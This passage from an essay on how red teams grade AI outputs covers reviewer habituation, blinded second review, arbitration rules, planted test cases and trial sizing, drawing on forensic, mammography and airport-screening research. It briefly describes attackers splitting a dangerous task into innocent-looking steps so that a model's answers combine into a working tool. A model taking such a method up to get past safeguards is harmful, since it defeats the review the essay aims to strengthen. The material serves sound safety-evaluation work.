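| Veteran whose sensitivity has fallen | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

Replacing the strict veteran with the recruit would catch more serious harms but more than triple the false alarms. Recalibrating the veteran, for example by having them regrade reference outputs and discuss the differences, would catch even more harms and keep their experience on the team. Only the veteran who can no longer tell the outputs apart both catches fewer serious harms and raises more false alarms than the recruit. The pain experiments and the mammography data suggest a stricter criterion more than lost sensitivity, so I would try recalibration first.

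If a team does want fixed terms, it can stagger them so that the reviewers who remember why last year's borderline cases got their grades don't all leave at once. If one of the 12 reviewers leaves each month, the team always has 11 people with at least a month's experience, and the average is about half a year. Veterans can still pass on a threshold for harm that has gradually risen, so recruits should grade the reference outputs before they learn how the veterans graded them.

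## Blinding and independent second review

Recruits who grade reference outputs before they see the veterans' grades are working blind. Blinding can stop reviewers from copying a colleague's mistake, finding what they expect to find or giving in to pressure. But blinding, such as hiding the model's name, won't make a reviewer who has stopped reacting to threats react more strongly. If blinding helps with habituation at all, it does so by letting a second, fresher reviewer reach their own conclusion.

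### What a team can hide

| Hidden from the reviewer | Bias this could remove | How it may get out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The first reviewer's grade | Anchoring, the pull of an opinion the reviewer has already seen | Comments, or a setting that reveals the grade |
| The red-teamer's identity | Deference to a senior colleague, or distrust of a junior one | Small teams know each other's style |
| The red-teamer's aim | Looking only for the harm the red-teamer was after | The prompts often make the aim obvious |
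| The model's name and version | Leniency towards a model with a good reputation | Familiar habits of phrasing |
| The expected result | Reading an unclear output as the expected one | Experience of how often attacks succeed |
| The release deadline | Pressure to pass borderline outputs | Rising workloads as the date approaches |

In a 2023 test, firearms examiners had to decide whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a sample bullet. None did, but on the three difficult comparisons 19% of the answers were false matches. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that some examiners later explained that they had assumed there must be a match. A reviewer who has heard that the latest model resists nearly every attack could make the opposite mistake and read a dangerous answer as harmless.

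### Experts who changed their minds

After the Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the case to an innocent man, and several other experts verified the match. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used this error to test five fingerprint experts. Each expert received a pair of prints that they themselves had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague told them that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked them to ignore that and judge only the prints. Three now said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by the original decision.

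Dror tested only five experts, and experts sometimes change their minds without any misleading story. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners on some of the same prints after seven months, and the examiners repeated 89% of their matches. If each of Dror's experts had an 11% chance of changing their mind anyway, four or more of the five would do so in fewer than one in a thousand experiments, so chance is a poor explanation.

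However, few reviewers will hear anything as suggestive as "this is the FBI's famous mistake". Milder information seems to have a smaller effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which fingerprint examiners heard that a suspect had confessed or had an alibi, and changed 17% of their earlier judgments. That is not far above the 11% in Ulery's retest, although the two studies used different prints.

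People's tendency to favour the conclusion they have been led to expect is well established. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review in which 29 studies, covering 14 forensic disciplines, showed this bias. In earlier experiments by Dror's group, an emotional story swayed students' judgements when the fingerprints were unclear, but hardly at all when they obviously matched or didn't. Blinding should likewise make the most difference to borderline outputs.

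Diagnosing skin biopsies is closer to severity grading, because pathologists place moles and melanomas on a scale from harmless to dangerous. Joann Elmore and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 149 specialists made 5,322 diagnoses, some after seeing an earlier doctor's opinion, according to dermsquared (2022). A more severe earlier diagnosis made the specialists more likely to raise their own, and a milder one made them more likely to lower it, even when their own diagnosis had been correct. Specialists who said earlier opinions did not influence them at all were swayed in much the same way, so a red team can't rely on reviewers to notice when a first grade has affected them.

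In the one study of second opinions in firearms casework, second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of the proposed conclusions when they hadn't seen them and 12.5% when they had, according to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services. The odds that an examiner's proposal became the final conclusion were also about 2.5 times higher for senior examiners than for junior ones.

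Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective", because it creates the impression that two people independently reached the same answer. The firearms study doesn't establish that, because it used real cases in which nobody knew the correct answer, so some of the extra disagreement could have come from blind examiners making mistakes. The biopsy trial is better evidence that seeing an earlier opinion can harm accuracy.

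### Misses that two reviewers share

A second reviewer is useful only if they catch what the first one missed. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share m of serious harms, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, 4% of harmful outputs get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the share is 8.8%. If they always miss the same outputs, it is 20%, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

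In a fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues, examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8% of matching pairs. The researchers estimate that a second examiner working independently would repeat 19% of these errors, so both would wrongly rule out 1.7% of matching pairs. If the errors were fully independent, that figure would be 0.8%. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.11 between the two examiners' errors.

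When the same examiners rechecked their errors seven months later, they repeated 30% of them. Rechecking their own work would therefore leave 2.7% of matching pairs wrongly ruled out, which implies a correlation of about 0.23 between an examiner's first and second errors. A second examiner is a better safeguard than the same examiner checking twice, but even examiners who don't know each other tend to make errors on the same difficult prints. Red-team reviewers who share an office, training and vague guidelines may have more errors in common than these examiners did.

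Copying has the same effect as correlation. If the second reviewer accepts the first grade without checking it 30% of the time and judges independently otherwise, both miss the same 8.8%, as they would with a correlation of 0.3. Blinding prevents the copying and lowers the figure to 4%.

If two reviewers' independent judgments are already correlated at 0.3, copying 30% of the first reviewer's grades raises the share of serious harms that both miss to 12.2%. Blinding reduces that share only to 8.8%, because it can't remove errors that both reviewers make separately for the same reason, such as habituation to the same threats.

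This implies that two reviewers who have spent months reading the same kind of material should share more misses than a heavily exposed reviewer and a fresh one. No known study has tested this prediction. Suppose two heavily exposed reviewers each miss 31% of serious harms, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Suppose also that a fresh reviewer misses 16%, and that these misses have a correlation of 0.1 with those of a heavily exposed reviewer.

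| Pair | Serious harms both miss |
|---|---|
| Two veterans | 16% |
| Veteran and fresh reviewer, correlation still 0.3 | 10% |
| Veteran and fresh reviewer, correlation 0.1 | 7% |

Most of the improvement in this example comes from the fresh reviewer's lower miss rate, and the rest from the lower correlation. The advantage could disappear if the fresh reviewer were inexperienced. A newcomer who doesn't recognise a coded phrase will miss it however strongly they react to violence, so the best partner for a veteran is probably an experienced reviewer who has recently been working on something else.

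The two reviewers should also read the outputs in different orders. If reviewers judge each output against the last few they read, two people who have just read the same series of extreme outputs will both underrate the next one, even if neither can see the other's grade. In the English mammogram trial, reversing the order for one reader did not help the pair find more cancers, but that trial tested for fading attention rather than this comparison effect.

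### Double reading and the rule for disagreements

The largest body of evidence on second review comes from breast screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) describes a Dutch programme in which the first reader recalled 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. A blinded second reader recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The second reader's extra recalls found one cancer for every seven or eight women, compared with one for every five for the first reader.

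The effect of a second review depends on how disagreements between the two reviewers are handled. The next table assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of serious harms, wrongly flags 10% of other outputs, and makes errors independently of the others.

| Rule | Serious harms caught | Other outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% |
| Escalate if either of two flags it | 96% | 19% |
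| Escalate only if both flag it | 64% | 1% |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 90% | 3% |

Requiring two reviewers to agree catches fewer serious harms than using a single reviewer. Arbitration, in which a third person settles disagreements, is the best compromise when false alarms are a serious problem. But it misses some harms that the "either" rule would have caught, because the arbitrator will sometimes side with the reviewer who missed them.

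A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues fits this pattern. The programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. It caught 83% of cancers when the second reader was blinded and 76% when the second reader could see the first decision. Blinding also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. The researchers had a third reader settle the disagreements retrospectively. With this arbitration, blinded reading would have caught 76% of cancers and unblinded reading 73%, less than half the original difference.

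In England, where centres already use arbitration, blinding did not detectably change the share of cancers caught. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.12 million women from the mammogram trial, about a third of whom had a blinded second reader.

| Outcome | Second reader blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
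| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers caught | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Blinding reduced false alarms. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision, and 69.8% of the time if they couldn't. Unblinded readers who went along with the first reader avoided a disagreement that would have sent the case to arbitration, where colleagues might have decided against recall.

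Blinding may not explain the whole difference. Centres chose whether to use it, and first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded. First readers had no earlier decision to copy, so the centres or their patients probably differed in other ways.

One of Cooper's findings weakens the case for blinding as protection against missed harms. Among first-time attenders whom the first reader had not recalled, the second reader recalled 2.3% whether or not they could see the first reader's decision, so that decision had no visible influence. This seems to conflict with the biopsy trial, in which milder diagnoses made later ones milder.

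The difference may come from how much the second person learned from the first opinion. English readers decide against recall for about 95% of women, so a first reader's "no" gives the second reader little information. A mild diagnosis of a suspicious mole is more informative. If this explanation is right, blinding would do little to reduce misses in a raw queue where nearly every grade is "not serious", and more in a filtered queue where one output in five is serious and a low grade is more informative.

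Blinding also depends on whether the software enforces it. English second readers can switch it off during a session or look in the paper notes, although Cooper and colleagues think that few have time to check the notes. A red team could let reviewers reveal an earlier grade only after submitting their own, and log when they reveal it.

### Severity depends on context

Hiding too much from a grader can make its grades less accurate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI Moderation, an automated grader that scored each answer without the request. It flagged 34 answers from one model, Llama-3, that a human annotator had not counted as harmful. At least 32 of these seem to have been refusals, mostly of requests for help with bombs or other weapons. The grader apparently flagged answers for mentioning a bomb even when they declined to help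 build one.

A reviewer who understands an answer correctly may still be unable to tell how serious it is. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the severity scheme used at the data company Scale AI. If a model writes a working program that scans for security weaknesses, the finding is of medium severity when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target, so a reviewer who saw only the program would have to guess which rating applied.

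Forensic scientists have had a similar argument, with some saying that more context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who found through modelling that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly when irrelevant information lowers the amount of evidence an examiner requires for a match.

That reply is weaker for red-teaming, where a missed harm is usually worse than a false alarm. A rumour that a certain red-teamer always finds terrible things might lower reviewers' criterion and help them catch more serious harms. But the rumour would affect only that person's finds, whereas a team can lower the criterion for every output by changing the guidelines.

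Staged disclosure can give reviewers the context they need without letting it shape their first impression. The forensic version, linear sequential unmasking, gives examiners information in a fixed order, starting with the evidence itself. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. An expanded version first presents information that is relevant, objective and unlikely to bias the examiner, and withholds irrelevant information. *Biased and Biasing* adds that even relevant information can mislead, since an examiner who has already seen the suspect's fingerprint may start to find its features in a smudge from the crime scene. Scientific American reports that some European laboratories use the method but that it is not yet common in the US.

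Scale AI's graders similarly score the request before reading the model's response, because the same prompt looks more malicious after a dangerous answer than after a harmless one. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. The two scores together determine the severity.

A red team could combine this scheme with sequential unmasking:

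1. The reviewer reads the request and scores what the user was trying to obtain.
2. They read the whole conversation and score how much the model's answers would help.
3. They assign a severity grade, and the software saves it.
4. They see the first reviewer's grade and reasons, and can revise their own grade while the original stays on record.

The model's name and release date would stay hidden throughout. Step 4 matters because a colleague may have noticed something the reviewer missed, and complete blinding would prevent the reviewer from using it. Keeping the original grade also lets the team measure how often reviewers change their minds, and in which direction.

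The order protects the request score better than the response score, because a reviewer who has just decided that the user is a criminal may find the answer more dangerous than it is. A team could avoid this by having different people score the request and the response. Long conversations are harder to divide, because a request such as "now do the next part" can't be understood without the model's previous answer. Attackers also break a dangerous task into innocent-looking steps whose answers can add up to a working tool, so Oathout and colleagues judge all the answers together.

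Separate scores may counter desensitization better than blinding does, because a reviewer can work out what the user still lacks without feeling shocked. They help less with abuse or hate speech, where the words themselves are harmful.

### How red teams grade now

Many published studies involve no human reviewers to blind. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues examined, only 13 used human annotation, while most relied on automated classifiers or language models. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. A single annotator did the human grading in Wan's own experiment, so we can't tell from it how often a second person would have disagreed. Commercial red teams may do better or worse, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that outsiders have little opportunity to study them.

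In Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), independent reviewers regraded 1,000 attacks that crowdworker red-teamers had already rated themselves, because self-ratings can depend on the type of attack and the rater's background. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two native speakers of each language independently scored responses in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin, and the researchers based their results on adjudicated scores.

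Google DeepMind tested a more elaborate procedure on 8,360 conversations. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), two annotators rated whether the model had broken a rule, on a four-point scale, and explained their answers. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations before giving their own rating. The researchers kept all three ratings and report that arbitrators typically weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side.

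The arbitrators were not blind, which is defensible because their job was to resolve a disagreement. The threshold for calling them in is a bigger weakness. Two annotators who choose "probably broken" and "probably not broken" disagree about whether the model broke the rule, but their ratings are only one point apart, which is too close to trigger arbitration. A team that wants to catch serious harms should call in a third reviewer whenever two ratings fall on opposite sides of the escalation line, however close the ratings are.

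Annotators in the STAR project agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa) of 0.50. They disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules, and some blamed the attacker for tricking the model. An arbitrator can settle one such case, but annotators will keep disagreeing about similar cases until someone rewrites the rule.

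It also matters whether the second reviewer belongs to the group being targeted. Annotators from the group that a conversation targeted judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. Two blinded reviewers from outside the group could therefore agree and still miss what a member would notice.

Reviewers can also disagree more often at some levels of severity than at others. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", which rarely affect a decision to escalate. But in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), in which 17 people rated the responses, disagreement exceeded 20% at the severe end of the scale for one model, Pixtral 12B. A team should therefore report agreement on its most severe grade separately.

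Technical harms should be reviewed by experts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings for prompts with the same dangerous content could differ by 100 points depending on the wording. It also warns that annotators may not know enough about nuclear reactors or cyberattacks to judge material about them. If neither reviewer is an expert, both will probably miss the same dangerous step, even if they work blind.

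*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared ways of organising second opinions on 240 skin lesions. Errors were lowest when every reviewer was a specialist and every lesion got a second opinion, but even this did not substantially reduce misdiagnosis.

Arbitration also doesn't catch serious harms that both reviewers pass, because the arbitrator reads only the outputs they disagree on. To find out how often both reviewers miss a harm, the team would have to plant outputs whose correct grades it already knew.

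## Planted cases and a trial that could test both measures

A red team knows how many outputs its reviewers escalated, but not how many serious harms they missed. If 80 outputs received the top grade last month, the queue might have contained 85 serious harms or 200. Rereading the outputs they passed is a slow way to find out. In the earlier raw-queue example, reviewers missed 30 serious outputs among nearly 100,000 others, so rereading 1,000 of the passed outputs would probably turn up none.

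Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from how many they catch twice, and a team could estimate the number of serious harms the same way with two reviewers. If each reviewer finds 80 harms and both find 64 of the same ones, the estimated total is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. But this assumes that their misses are independent. If the true total is 100 and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both would find about 69 of the same harms, and the estimate would be 93. Together they would have found 91, so the team would think it had missed two serious harms when it had missed nine.

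Planted cases avoid this problem because the team already knows the correct grades.

### Fictional threats at airports

Many airports plant cases with a system called threat image projection. Software adds a prerecorded X-ray of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, they check the bag again without the added image. They also get a message if they miss a planted threat. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain.

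Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to a pass rate of about 85% rather than the average 79%. Performance on planted cases is therefore some evidence of real detection, although screeners found fictional threats more often than real ones.

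One reason is that some fictional threats look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate 600 images, and 34% of the images seemed to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), 83 other screeners searched for the threats. Threats at odd angles to the rest of the luggage were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing this clue would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Excluding the simplest bags lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points.

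Surroundings that make a planted case easy to spot can therefore inflate the score more than signs of tampering do. For a red team, a poison recipe deep in a rambling role-play is a better test than the same recipe in a two-line answer.

The airport's average hit rate also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. In a study of habituation, familiarity with the planted cases could hide a real decline in detection. The system provided no usable false-alarm rate, so the researchers couldn't separate sensitivity from criterion.

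### Whether planting improves detection

Planted cases can change the performance they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen, with and without extra planted trials that contained a target. In all four experiments, students found more of the ordinary targets with the planted trials than without them. In the last, the hit rate rose from 69% to 74%.

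The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os but only one of these letters appeared in the planted trials, they got no better at finding the other. Likewise, planting only bomb recipes might help red-teamers find bomb recipes but not coded threats.

Feedback seems to matter less than the planting itself. Students who were told whether they had found each planted target had a higher overall hit rate (75% compared with 68%). But the gap was not detectably larger in the part of the experiment with planted targets than in the part without them, where nobody got feedback, so it may reflect a difference between the two groups of students. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because without it, someone who misses a planted target won't know it was there.

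They interpret the improvement as better sensitivity because false alarms did not increase, but false alarms were so rare that a small change in criterion would have been hard to detect. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

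Planting cases may not add much to a good second review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. The stronger argument for planted cases is that they let a team measure how often it misses harmful outputs.

### Building cases for red-team review

Companies that buy data labelling often mix in "gold" items, whose answers they already know, to catch workers who click at random. These items are usually easy, like the clear violations in the image-blurring study, so they are unlikely to reveal differences in detection.

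A planted case should be hard to spot but easy to grade once spotted. Three experts could grade each candidate independently, with unlimited time, and write down their reasons. The team would keep a case as "serious" only if all three gave it the top grade. At least one expert should come from outside the team, because veterans whose standards have drifted together would agree on the wrong grade.

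The most realistic planted case is a real output from the team's archive that no current reviewer has seen. If the team has to insert a harmful passage into another transcript, the passage should match the model's style and the surrounding conversation. The team can test the planted cases by asking people outside the trial to pick them out of a mixed set. If those people do better than chance, the cases need more work.

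The set should cover every harm type the team wants to measure, and it needs three kinds of case:

- serious harms, to measure the hit rate
- moderate harms that resemble them, to measure false alarms
- neutral rare targets, such as the recommendations for a fictional hotel described earlier, to measure attention without distress

The neutral targets should match the serious harms in length and position, and be about as rare as a single harm type. No reviewer should see the same planted case twice, and the team should retire cases that people have started to discuss.

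### What can go wrong

Reviewers may recognise planted cases, but they don't always. When Evans and colleagues inserted 100 mammograms into a hospital's screening work, no radiologist reported noticing that a case was planted. The cases had fictitious names and histories, and the radiologists had agreed beforehand to take part. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal final report on it. Red-team software would also have to stop planted cases from triggering a real emergency response, without blocking the response to genuine cases.

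Raising prevalence is a bigger problem in queues where serious harms are rare. A reviewer who reads 1,800 outputs a week from the earlier raw queue would see about two serious harms. Planting another 20 would multiply that number by 11 and probably make the reviewer less strict. In the filtered queue, where one output in five is serious, the same reviewer would already see 360, and 20 more would hardly matter. The planted cases would also add less exposure to serious harms than the reviewer usually gets in two hours.

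A team can't plant some kinds of material at all. Most countries prohibit creating or possessing sexual images of children, and working instructions for a pathogen are dangerous to store even where they are legal. A team could plant instructions with a deliberate error, but an expert who noticed the error would be right to give them a lower grade. The team may have to accept that it can't measure its hit rate for such harms, and that results for other harms may not apply to them.

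### A two-by-two trial

A trial could test rotation and blinding together by randomly assigning reviewers to one of two schedules and outputs to one of two kinds of second review.

| | Second reviewer sees the first grade | Second reviewer is blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Usual practice | Blinding only |
| Rotation | Rotation only | Both |

The fixed group would spend 28 weeks on the filtered queue. The rotation group would alternate between four weeks on that queue and four weeks checking harmless answers for factual errors, starting and ending on the filtered queue. Both reviewers of an output would come from the same group.

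The main test would take place in week 28, when each reviewer would grade 20 planted serious harms without feedback. By then the rotation group would have been back on the filtered queue for three weeks, so the novelty of returning should have worn off. A similar test in week 1 would provide a baseline.

The outcomes would be:

- **Hit rate and false-alarm rate:** both calculated from the first reviewer's grades for the planted cases.
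- **Severity error:** the reviewer's grade minus the experts' grade, averaged over all planted harms. A negative average means underrating. The team should also report the average size of the errors, since high and low grades can cancel out.
- **Distress:** the score on a short questionnaire such as the CORE-10, every month.
- **Shared misses:** the share of planted serious harms that both reviewers pass, which is the main outcome for blinding.

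The second reviewer's own hit rate would be misleading, because a reviewer who copies a correct grade scores a hit.

The team should also record how many harmful outputs each person has read. After 28 weeks, the rotation group would have spent 16 weeks on the filtered queue, so an extra test of the fixed group in week 16 would let the team compare the groups at roughly equal exposure. If the fixed group's hit rate in week 16 matched the rotation group's in week 28, rotation would probably have only postponed the decline. If the rotation group did better, the time away may have helped people recover. The rotation group would need an extra test too, perhaps in week 20, to give both groups the same practice with planted cases.

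### How many cases and reviewers

Suppose the fixed group's hit rate is 80% and the rotation group's is 90%. The number of planted serious cases needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The answer is about 199.

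This treats every grading as independent, but a strict reviewer will tend to miss several cases. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much more alike one reviewer's results are than results from different reviewers. With m cases per reviewer, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

If each reviewer grades 20 planted cases and the ICC is 0.05, the factor is 1.95 and the trial needs about 388 gradings per group. That takes 20 reviewers in each group, or 40 altogether. Several reviewers can grade the same planted text, so the team doesn't need hundreds of different texts.

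| Planted serious cases per reviewer | Gradings needed per group | Reviewers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 239 | 48 |
| 10 | 289 | 29 |
| 20 | 388 | 20 |
| 50 | 687 | 14 |
| 100 | 1,184 | 12 |

Even with unlimited planted cases, the trial would need about ten reviewers per group. A team of 12 would have only six per group, so planting more cases can't make up for its small size.

An ICC of 0.05 is a guess, but airport data suggest that it is reasonably cautious. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 fictional threats per screener to measure differences between screeners with a reliability of 0.7, which implies an ICC of about 0.02. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) report an ICC of 0.10 in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, but it is on a different scale and includes variation between work sessions. On the scale used here,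 the differences between screeners alone come to about 0.03. With an ICC of 0.02, the trial would need only 275 gradings per group. But red-teamers may differ more than airport screeners do, because they have no common certification.

Testing blinding could require a larger trial. In one earlier example, blinding reduced the share of serious harms that both reviewers missed from 12.2% to 8.8%. Detecting that difference would take about 1,275 planted cases with each kind of second review, but the 40-reviewer trial would provide only 400 for each. That trial would have close to 80% power to detect the fall from 8.8% to 4% in the other earlier example. Testing whether blinding works better with rotation than without it would take about four times as many cases as testing for an overall effect of the same size.

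Small teams would therefore have to pool their data. Four teams of 12 could run the rotation part if they used the same planted cases and grading scheme. Each team should randomise its own reviewers, so that differences between companies aren't mistaken for effects of rotation. Pooling can be difficult even within one organisation. According to HSToday's account of a government audit, US airports did not send complete threat-projection results to the national database in any fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software.

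The results would be too imprecise to judge individual reviewers. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted harms, their true hit rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for a worker, and reaching that level took an average of 214 fictional threats per screener.

### Which results would point to which cause

A fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80% has different explanations depending on the false-alarm rate. If that rate started at 10% and falls to about 4%, the criterion has become stricter and sensitivity hasn't changed. If it rises to 20%, sensitivity has fallen and the criterion is still neutral. If it is about 9%, reviewers may be passing one output in nine without reading it. Telling 9% from 4% would take about 380 planted non-serious outputs per group, before allowing for differences between reviewers.

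A stricter criterion could result from habituation, low prevalence or comparison with extreme recent outputs. The neutral targets and the timing help separate these causes.

| Cause | Serious harms | Neutral rare targets | Timing and what reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term habituation to harm | More misses or lower grades | No change | Present at the start of a shift, grows with exposure, and shrinks after time away |
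| Criterion shift from recent extreme outputs | Lower grades and fewer false alarms | No change | Follows extreme batches and shrinks after milder examples |
| Fatigue | More misses | More misses | Grows during a shift and shrinks after rest |
| Low prevalence | More misses and fewer false alarms | More misses if they are also rare | Persists after rest and shrinks when targets become common |

Reading times can help too. In the airport data from Latscha and colleagues, as a session went on, screeners spent less time on the threats they missed, while the time they took to find the others hardly changed. If red-teamers also spend less time on the cases they miss as a shift goes on, that would suggest hasty reading.

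The trial would hold prevalence roughly constant, so measuring the low-prevalence effect itself would take the four-queue comparison described earlier.

If rotation improved detection of serious harms but not of neutral targets, the fixed group might have become habituated, or the rotated group might have been comparing outputs with milder recent examples. Giving half of each group reference examples just before the final test could help distinguish these explanations. If the examples removed the difference between the groups, the fixed group probably needed recalibration more than time away. If rotation improved detection of both kinds of target, the benefit probably came from rest or variety.
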